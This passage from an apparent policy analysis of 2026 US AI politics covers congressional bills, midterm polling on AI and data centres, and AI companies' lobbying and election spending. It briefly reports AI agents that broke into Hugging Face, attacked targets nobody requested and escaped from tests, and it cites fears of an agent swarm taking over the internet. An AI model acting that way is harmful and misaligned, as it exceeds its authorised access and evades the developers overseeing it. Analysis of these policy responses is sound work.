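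The proposal with the best prospects was a bill that Cruz was drafting with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Gold's sources in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) said it was the only viable option before 2027 and might appear within a week. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* traces it to a bill he and Klobuchar introduced in 2023. LaCasse's report that Coxon's resignation largely motivated the bill therefore can't be right, though the resignation may have sped up the negotiations.

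Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal also returned to S. 2938, a bill they had introduced in 2025 to create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a week after Coxon's resignation, they asked congressional leaders for a vote on it. Their letter cited the summer's hacks, which they said had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. But they sent it eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, so the warnings probably prompted them to write.

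The table shows when the main proposals of these months appeared and whether they had an earlier version.

| Proposal | When sponsors announced or revived it | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | July 23, 2 days after OpenAI's disclosure | Draft dated July 13 |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | July 23, 2 days after OpenAI's disclosure | Discussion draft from about the start of June |
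| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders, Casar) | September 3, 44 days after OpenAI's disclosure | Apparently new as a bill, though campaigners had sought a pause since 2023 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | September 9, 50 days after OpenAI's disclosure | Apparently new |
| S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | September 15, 7 days after Coxon's resignation | The same bill, from 2025 |
| Catastrophic-risk bill (Thune, Klobuchar, Cruz) | Still in draft in mid-September | Bill from 2023 |

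Sponsors who already had a draft responded within a week, while the two apparently new proposals took more than six weeks. That supports Kingdon's view that advocates have to prepare solutions before a window opens. However, this evidence comes from only a handful of bills, and the slower sponsors may have had other reasons for waiting, including the August recess.

### How Johnson and Trump responded

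The House had one working week left before a recess that would last until after the election. In his interviews on Sunday, September 13, Johnson signaled that it would not act on AI that week. He said that legislation couldn't be rushed and that Congress should "not smother American innovation". As Speaker he largely controls what reaches the House floor, so this ruled out a House vote before November, no matter how many members had become worried.

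Trump went further the next day, after the heads of several leading AI companies had called for slower development. He wrote on his social media site that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", and compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. By making that comparison, he encouraged Republicans to treat worry about AI as an attack on him, which made it politically riskier for them to join Democrats on a bill. His post also made a veto more likely, though he did not threaten one.

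In that post Trump attacked the prediction of human extinction and did not mention the breach at Hugging Face. The prediction was easier to attack because it was a forecast about the next decade, while nobody could dispute that OpenAI's models had broken into another company, since OpenAI had admitted it. Coxon and Hubinger's warnings brought in more lawmakers than earlier warnings had, but they also shifted the argument from the breach to what AI might do in the future.

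### How well focusing-event theory fits

The July breach meets most of Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. It was sudden and, as far as anyone knew, almost unprecedented. It did some harm and raised the possibility of worse, and most lawmakers learned of it when the public did. But it lacked a community of victims, since the injured party was a technology company, whose chief executive said in OpenAI's announcement that he was grateful for the collaboration.

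Kahn and Forlini report that some security experts had expected policymakers to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", and they asked whether this was it. The comparison is apt, though perhaps not as those experts intended, because Birkland uses Three Mile Island as an example of an accident with few concrete political results. Such an event should bring attention and campaigning but little legislation, as happened here.

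This is only modest support for Birkland, because it is too early to say that Congress has failed to act. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act about seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez spill, and fewer than five months have gone by since OpenAI's disclosure. Solender notes that crises are the most common occasion for the parties to cooperate, and gives examples from 2021 and 2022. The closest parallel among them is the 2022 gun safety law, but Congress passed it a month after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and no AI incident of 2026 had comparable victims.

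The September reaction is harder to reconcile with the theory, since a resignation and some social media posts are not a disaster. The warning was not new either. Company leaders had signed a statement about extinction in 2023, and other lab employees had spoken out since. But by September, lawmakers had spent the summer hearing about AI agents that escaped from tests. This fits the research that DeLeo and colleagues cite, in which windows open as experience of a problem accumulates. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, had made a similar point to Kahn and Forlini in July. He doubted that the breach alone would lead to regulation, but thought regulators had now had several "wake-up moments". The reaction may also have been stronger because Coxon's thread spread very quickly, the election was two months away, and OpenAI was lobbying Congress for a law that same week.

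Mythos is a different kind of exception. It had no victims and caused no great public outcry, yet in about ten weeks the administration went from opposing AI regulation to issuing a testing order and imposing export controls. Birkland's cases are mostly events that influenced policy through the public, the press and organised groups, whereas Mythos did so through a few security officials who understood what it could do and worked in the executive branch, which can act without a vote. Alarm among experts may be enough to change a president's position, at least for a while, but it doesn't seem to be enough for Congress.

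### Changed minds or a changed agenda

An incident has changed a politician's mind if the politician then supports something they had opposed. Congress held no vote on a frontier bill that could show this, so the evidence comes from statements and drafts. Most of it suggests that positions did not change. Casar, Warner, Lieu, Hawley and Blumenthal all wanted federal rules before July. The changes Buchanan describes between the early draft of the FRONTIER Act and the July bill responded to colleagues' complaints about preemption of state laws, not to the breach.

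Cruz attacked AI safety advocates in 2025, but by September 2026 he was helping to write a safety bill. The July breach doesn't seem to have changed his position. In June, a month before OpenAI's disclosure, he was already reported to favour narrow federal action on catastrophic risks. When he described the bill in September, he said it addressed biological and nuclear threats, and he did not mention AI agents that escape from tests.

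The agenda changed as lawmakers who had rarely spoken about AI began to do so. Two House members started a caucus for small AI businesses that would also work on federal rules, and Sanders invited colleagues to a closed briefing with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. House Democrats began planning a select committee on AI, with subpoena power, in case they won the majority, though Democrats on committees that already oversee AI might resist it. In Herweg's terms, an agenda window opened in Congress in June and opened wider in September. Even so, one critic noted in September that the Senate Commerce Committee had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months. No decision window opened before the election, because Johnson, Guthrie and Trump each held a veto point and none had changed his mind.

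The White House is the most likely example of a real change of view. Kahn and Forlini say its shift away from a hands-off approach began with Mythos. The June export controls were a stronger intervention than anything in Biden's revoked order. Trump's September posts suggest the change was limited. He and his officials had come to see AI-assisted hacking as a national security problem, but he still rejected the broader claim that AI could escape human control.

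In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on January 3. Democrats had won the House, and on November 18 they elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the chamber. From January he will help set the House agenda, which will give his bill an advantage that none of the year's incidents gave it.

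## AI as a voting issue in the 2026 midterm elections

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and gained six governorships. Lau and colleagues wrote that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI policy. Few people in Congress had expected this. In Punchbowl News' spring survey of senior congressional staff, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6 percent named AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93 percent named inflation and the cost of living.

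Voters acted on AI in November mainly by opposing data centers. How much that helps a frontier safety bill depends on what the polls and ballots measured.

### The exit poll question

Talk of a mandate rests largely on an NBC News exit poll in which 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56 percent. News outlets describe the item differently. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* refers to "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* mentions only data centers. The Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026), which draws on the Associated Press's voter poll, reports that about a quarter of voters called "AI" crucial.

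These accounts probably all describe the same survey question. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) explains that SSRS polled tens of thousands of voters for several news organisations. The Associated Press, one of those organisations, puts the sample at roughly 100,000. The margin of error for the full sample is 0.6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to have affected the overall results much.

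The question's wording is a bigger problem. It asked about AI and data centers together, so someone who fears a rogue model and someone whose electricity bill has gone up could give the same answer. It measured how important the issue was to voters but not what they wanted done about it, so a voter who wants a data center for the tax revenue could also have called it crucial. Voters could call as many issues crucial or major as they liked, and about nine in ten did so for the cost of living. The 56 percent figure is therefore good evidence that most voters had AI or data centers in mind, but it can't show which of the two they meant or how many changed their vote.

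### What voters mention without a prompt

For decades Gallup has asked Americans an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", and sorted the answers into categories. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone in July. Less than 1 percent gave an answer in the category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", while 28 percent named the government or poor leadership. From January to June, the technology category reached 1 percent only in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Mythos alarmed officials but hardly registered with the public on this measure. Gallup finished the July interviews two days before OpenAI disclosed its breach, so the results don't measure any effect of the later incidents.

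On other poll questions, the share of respondents who cite AI as an issue ranges from almost nothing to a majority, depending on how much the pollster prompts them. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026) asked registered voters in July which one issue they most wanted candidates to talk about, and AI was not among the answers that reached 4 percent. A late-October Harris poll, described in Common Dreams' *With Trump in Office, 'Corruption' Becomes Key Issue for Midterm Voters*, asked for the single most important issue, and AI was not in the top five. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked about each of 16 named issues, and AI came eleventh, slightly ahead of the environment.

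| Poll | What voters were asked | AI | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, July | Name the country's most important problem | Under 1% | Government, 28% |
| Pew Research Center, July | Name the one issue candidates should discuss | Under 4% | Economy, 29% |
| Harris, October | The single most important issue for their vote | Outside the top five, the fifth being at 5% | Cost of living, 36% |
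| Pew Research Center, October | Whether each of 16 issues is "very important" to their vote | 44% | Economy, 84% |
| NBC exit poll, November | Whether AI and data centers were a "crucial" or "major" factor | 56% | Cost of living, about 90% in the Associated Press's analysis |

Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, anticipated this pattern early in the year and thought the low figures were misleading. In his view, poll respondents report concerns about AI under other names, such as inequality, job prospects or environmental harm, because people stop calling it AI once it affects them. Gallup's July categories allow a rough check. Unemployment got 1 percent, the gap between rich and poor 2 percent, and the environment 1 percent, while corporate corruption, energy and children's needs each got less than 1 percent. Even if everyone who gave these answers was thinking of AI,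 they would make up about 5 percent of the public. Only a few categories are large enough to include many voters concerned about AI, and the most likely is the cost of living, at 11 percent, so Leicht's argument works only if many voters blame AI for their bills.

Some AI-related worries grew. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27 percent of workers feared technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Annenberg's surveys found that opposition to local data centers also rose sharply between winter and summer.

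### Forty local victories

Voters could decide data center policy directly through ballot measures. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states, and voters chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Press totals vary, partly because some trackers cover the whole year. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) cites a Ballotpedia count of at least 50 measures that year, and 46 of the 47 decided measures went against developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings on large industrial projects.

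The most common data center measure on 2026 ballots, especially in the Midwest, capped a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Some measures were temporary pauses of about 180 days. A few were much stricter, including a Kansas measure that imposes a ten-year ban on data centers using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day and can be reversed only by another public vote. Most of the measures were not bans, despite the headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). The article counts at least six places that voted for a ban. About half of the measures were in Ohio, where the cities of Urbana and Hubbard approved outright bans with 76 and 77 percent of the vote.

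Support for a proposal often shrinks once opponents start campaigning, but support for restricting data centers seems to have held. In the NBC exit poll, 76 percent of voters nationally said they would oppose a data center in their community. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77 percent of those voting on the measures rejected development, although a campaign group estimated that the industry's side had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Citizens had put more than half of the measures on the ballot and were presumably already angry, so the towns were not a random sample. But the result is much firmer evidence of what people will vote for than any poll on AI safety, because these voters decided on a specific rule after hearing the industry's case.

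### Candidates who ran on AI

In Ohio's Senate race, Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centers a central part of his campaign, calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Brown won 50 percent to 45.1 percent in a state that Trump had carried three times, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The president of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, said the issue cost Husted the race. Such groups have an interest in saying so, but the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee had warned earlier in the year that data centers were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University whose institute found that 55 percent of Ohio adults opposed data centers in their communities, cautioned against attributing the result directly to that opposition.

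The Texas results are harder to interpret. Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", then announced a halt to new data center permits as opposition grew. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the halt a pause "in name only", promised a real moratorium and won. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for Senate, had also changed his position on data centers and also lost. Voters may have doubted that the two men meant their late changes of position, or Texas Republicans may have lost for reasons other than data centers.

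Hardly any of the campaigning on AI was about dangerous models, but a few winners had taken positions on them as well. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan by campaigning mainly against local data centers, and that he also called for a pause in AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's senator-elect, was outspoken on data centers and has proposed banning both superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable ones. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in California, and his agenda includes independently verified safety standards. These three will be useful allies for frontier AI legislation, but their victories are weak evidence that voters want it, since nobody can tell which parts of their platforms won the votes.

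### Other reasons the Democrats won

The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and Trump was unpopular. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll on the eve of the vote, 48 percent of people who had voted or planned to said they were voting against him and 25 percent for him, according to *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026). Only 25 percent thought the war with Iran had been worth it. Consumer prices had risen 3.7 percent in a year, and in the Associated Press's poll about two-thirds of voters said Trump's policies had added to inflation.

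These explanations can account for most of the result without AI. About nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, and about six in ten of those backed Democrats for the House, which alone gave Democrats roughly 54 percent of the vote.

The same arithmetic weakens a popular argument that data centers mattered in the election. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most people who opposed a local data center voted Democratic. But when a party wins more than half the vote and three-quarters of voters share an opinion, most people with that opinion will have voted for the party even if the opinion changed nobody's vote. Most Republicans in the CBS poll also opposed a local data center, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

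Supporters of the AI explanation reply that data centers were part of the cost of living. Lori Lodes of Climate Power, an advocacy group, said the issue "really defined affordability". Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Capital B, in a story republished by Mother Jones, that people on the doorstep brought up utility bills and data centers "almost every time". That is plausible for electricity, but petrol, which the Iran war made more expensive, was a bigger part of the recent price rises. It went up 9.1 percent in September and accounted for more than half of that month's increase in consumer prices, according to Outlook India's *Trump Agenda Trails Cost Of Living And Iran War In Voters' Priorities*.

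AI probably increased Democratic margins where a data center was already a local controversy, and it may have made a difference in one or two close races. Democrats would very likely have won nationally even if AI had not been an issue. A proper test of the local effect would compare the swing in places with a data center dispute to the swing in similar places without one.

### From electricity bills to frontier models

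The concerns that people group under "AI" call for different laws. Regulators can deal with electricity bills by making data centers pay for the power lines they need, and towns can deal with noise and water use through zoning. Workers may want retraining, and parents may want limits on chatbots. Child safety barely showed up in the election polls, but it matters more in Congress, where Leicht notes that few members want to vote against it. None of these measures would stop a model from helping to build a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

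Public anger over data centers could still help frontier rules, because it gives politicians a reason to stop siding with the industry. In Pew's October survey, 61 percent of voters disliked leaders who support building data centers nearby, and 8 percent liked them. Among Republican voters, 44 percent disliked them and 14 percent liked them. CBS also found that people who think AI does more harm than good are more opposed to data centers. Later in November, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen members have joined. It plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents and help write bills.

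The local limits might also slow AI development directly, since 25 megawatts is far too little for a large training site. But a developer can build in the next county, and the National Law Review article points out that scarcer permits make existing data centers more valuable. A moratorium in a state as large as Texas would be a bigger obstacle.

Legislators may respond to public anger about AI without regulating frontier models. On November 9, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that changes federal permitting and tells energy regulators to protect households from data center costs. The frontier safety bills were still pending. This fits Schiff's finding that Congress follows public attention to AI when the public is talking about the economy, but it doesn't prove that the energy bill displaced the safety bills. Senators had introduced the energy bill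 in September, and nobody has shown that it took time or votes from a safety bill.

Party politics could do more damage to frontier safety policy. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Democratic voters but only 34 percent of Republican voters called AI very important to their vote, and Democrats disliked supporters of local data centers much more strongly than Republicans did. If frontier safety becomes part of the same campaign, it will gain enthusiasm on the left but may lose the Republican votes it needs in the Senate.

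Leicht advised tying frontier rules to concerns voters already have, because negotiators would otherwise drop the rules when they got in the way. For example, a child safety law could require tests for deception and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its users) instead of age checks, and developers could use the same tests on more capable systems. This approach is sensible for child safety and perhaps for jobs, but it is hard to see how it would work for electricity bills, the concern with the most votes behind it, because lowering bills has nothing to do with whether a model is safe.

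Polling also weakens Democrats' claim to a mandate. In July, 51 percent of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Voters have made it risky for candidates to be seen as supporting data centers, but they have not chosen between audits, licences and a pause. Politicians may still read a broader message into the election result, and in Kingdon's account, what matters is how they perceive the national mood. Leicht expected a window for AI legislation to open soon after the new Congress takes office in January 2027, as members who had been content to wait start wanting their names on a bill. He thought it would begin to close in late 2027, when presidential candidates would gain more from fighting over AI than from settling it.

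## How AI companies and their spending affect what can pass

A handful of companies will bear most of the cost of any frontier law that the new Congress takes up. They can lobby against it, spend money on elections, endorse it, or, because they know the technology better than legislators do, offer to write it. Wilson's reasoning implies that they will fight the burdensome parts. Yet by September 2026 the heads of several leading companies were publicly asking for binding rules or a slower pace. On September 14, according to WLRN, Trump asked when in the history of business anyone had seen "the Leaders of an Industry call for Regulation" that could bankrupt them. The details of their requests, which changed several times, partly explain why they made them.

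### OpenAI, from licensing to testing

In May 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency that could grant and revoke licences. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that frontier rules should come from Washington. It published its detailed federal plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on June 2, 2026. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before release, and large developers would hire an outside auditor every year. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and a company could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI was therefore asking for a weaker regulator than Altman had in 2023, although its models had become far more capable.

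Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as the blueprint, examined what Congress would need to build to make the plan work. CAISI's staffing would limit how strong the evaluations could be. The blueprint did not define "severe risk", and there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Khan worried most about the order of events, because Congress could preempt state laws in a day, while the federal replacement might take years to build.

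OpenAI's blueprint also limited incident reporting to "deployed models". The model that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased, so the blueprint apparently would not have required OpenAI to report the breach.

On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wanted Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourned, including common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. The requirements would apply only to the few companies at the frontier and should not indirectly restrict open models, which anyone can download. Developers would have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and notify any organisation whose systems a model broke into during development. That would close the gap in the June plan. Lehane also proposed voluntary industry standards,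 with or without government support, and international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop.

The post endorsed four California bills. "Some of these bills we did not endorse in the past," Lehane wrote, without saying which. He attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the bills, because all four had already passed the Legislature. SB 813 and AB 1405 leave audits voluntary, and AB 1864 applies to companies that make synthetic DNA. Only SB 1119, which requires audits and parental controls for chatbots that children use, would impose much on OpenAI.

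Lehane also said OpenAI had supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, along with mandatory audits in a pending Massachusetts bill. Supporting audits is a real concession, since the industry had helped defeat them in New York and California. But the post doesn't date this support, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI backed the laws early enough to help them pass. It also doesn't name a federal bill, though OpenAI said it expected to support one that materially raised safety standards.

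### Anthropic and the call for a slower pace

Anthropic had usually been friendlier to regulation. After winning amendments to SB 1047, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* names Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as the freeze's most aggressive industry backers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the freeze in an op-ed and proposed a federal transparency rule instead, according to *In 10 years, all bets are off*. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 shortly before the Legislature passed it.

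In June 2026, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic asked for considerably more. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed the tests, which is why Khan compares the plan to aviation regulation.

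On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development around that summer, and that the agents in the Hugging Face breach had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time, but he now thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

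His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
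3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all backed Dario Amodei's essay calling for slower frontier development the same day, but none of them named a limit on his own company's progress. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* quotes their replies. Altman promised to give evaluators the same access, Musk wrote "Dario is right," and Hassabis said the essay pointed in the right direction but the details still needed work. Later that month the leading companies signed a mostly voluntary accord with the White House.

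### A lawsuit over slowing down together

Six days after the essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, giving subscribers less for their money. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Besides the replies to Amodei, the plaintiffs cite a July statement by senior employees of several AI companies. This appears to be the open letter, described in Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, in which more than 1,300 employees asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

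A few approving posts on social media are thin evidence of a binding agreement. But even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage talks about pacing. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* notes that Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Without the government's help, the companies can't arrange a joint slowdown without legal risk. A law that imposed the same delay on all of them would largely avoid this problem.

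### The bill Anthropic took to Congress

Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). In October Politico revealed that the company had been privately offering lawmakers a draft bill. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the results and submit to regular outside evaluation. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches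 its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

The threshold closely resembles the definition of a catastrophe in California's SB 53, which helps define the dangers that a company must plan for and disclose. Anthropic's draft used the same numbers much more leniently, as the minimum danger at which the government could act.

The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In June Anthropic had said that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, at first called the draft "pretty reasonable", though he judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two main ways, on the power to write detailed rules and the power to order an emergency shutdown. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI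 Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* also quotes Bullock's praise for its provisions on auditors, who would work continuously and have better access to information than under the FRONTIER Act.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft left out some things the company wanted because ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. He promised to revise the preemption clause. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he also pointed out that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit other regulation. This fairly describes the bargaining, but it does not explain why a company that favours regulation would concede preemption in its opening offer.

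On November 30, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They were far stricter than the draft. The table compares them with the companies' earlier proposals. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the principles in the most detail.

| | OpenAI's blueprint, June | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
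|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to block a model | None | Government could block or reverse a release | Only through a judge, and only for an imminent catastrophe | Regulators could block release, training or internal use |
| State frontier laws | Overridden once a federal system exists | Kept unless Congress passes a strong law | Partly overridden | Mostly kept, and states could go further |
| AI that builds better AI | Measure progress | Test for the risk | No limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one |

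Amodei wanted regulators to stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match, though he proposed no figures. According to thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei said complying with a federal law should not protect a company from being sued. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, but Amodei described the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

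### What the election money bought

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light federal regulation, started in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which funds allies in both parties and punishes opponents. Its main donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. By its own count, the network raised $125 million in 2025, although its main committee reported raising $50.3 million directly (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026). Its rival, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter rules. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026) reported that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

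By Election Day, Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Voters elected 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates, with two races still uncalled, and 10 of Public First's 17. These results are weak evidence of which group was more persuasive, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and had hardly any record on AI.

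Individual races are more informative. The amounts below also come from Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*; UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*; and Fox News, *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, New York House primary | Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, Public First $15 million for him | Lost |
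| Valerie Foushee, North Carolina House primary | Public First, over $1.6 million for her | Won |
| Melissa Bean, Illinois House primary | Leading the Future, over $1 million for her | Won |
| Scott Wiener, California House seat | Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him | Won |
| Darline Graham, South Carolina Senate seat | Leading the Future and a linked group, $4.1 million to $4.8 million for her | Lost |
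| Byron Donalds, Florida governor | Leading the Future, over $2 million for him | Won |

Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was Leading the Future's first major target. He blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat in the June primary, but the group supporting him spent nearly twice as much, so the race is poor evidence that industry money can beat a supporter of regulation. Other legislators may still have learned from it that sponsoring an AI law can bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising.

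The victory also cost Leading the Future further donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second planned donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Both networks largely stayed out of the general election. An Intercept analysis summarised by HR NEWS found that they spent $50.7 million in primaries and put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

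Leading the Future's money did not reliably win politicians over to its funders' positions. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation that the funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, thinks members of Congress now fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money. He works for a progressive advocacy group, but the polls on data centers make his view plausible.

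Leading the Future can block bills with a weaker election record than its opponents need to pass them, because stopping a bill takes fewer votes than passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Even if all 56 Democrats voted for a bill, its supporters would need four Republicans.

### Removing an obstacle or writing the rules

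Company support helps some bills. California's SB 53 passed after legislators removed the duties that the industry most disliked. Companies also supply complete draft bills, which the senators at the 2023 hearing did not have. Cimino said Anthropic wrote its draft because federal policymakers wanted to see its ideas written as a bill. Companies now do much of the work of developing proposals, which Kingdon calls the policy stream.

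Critics answer that the companies are writing rules to suit themselves. In October 2025, David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its favor and blamed it for state laws that he said hurt startups. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic's proposals to approval rules so costly that they keep generic drugs off the market. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is also suspicious, noting that the man proposing a slowdown runs the company that is winning the race, but he wants more regulation.

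The claim about startups is the weaker part of this criticism. Anthropic's framework covers only companies that develop very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. OpenAI would also exempt small developers. Khan does identify a possible barrier, since audits and evaluations would add costs for any company about to reach the frontier, but few startups are close to that point. The size of those costs would depend on a threshold that OpenAI did not specify.

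There is much better evidence that the companies shape rules to limit what the government can do to them. OpenAI's blueprint would not have let the government block a model, and Anthropic's draft would have made blocking one very hard. Both would have overridden state laws. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's models offline in June, and under the draft it would have needed a judge's order to do so. Bullock suggested a more sympathetic reason for this restriction, that a president hostile to one AI company could abuse a broad shutdown power. Anthropic had grounds to worry about that, since the administration had also banned it from the Pentagon. But the restriction would have protected every other developer too, including careless ones.

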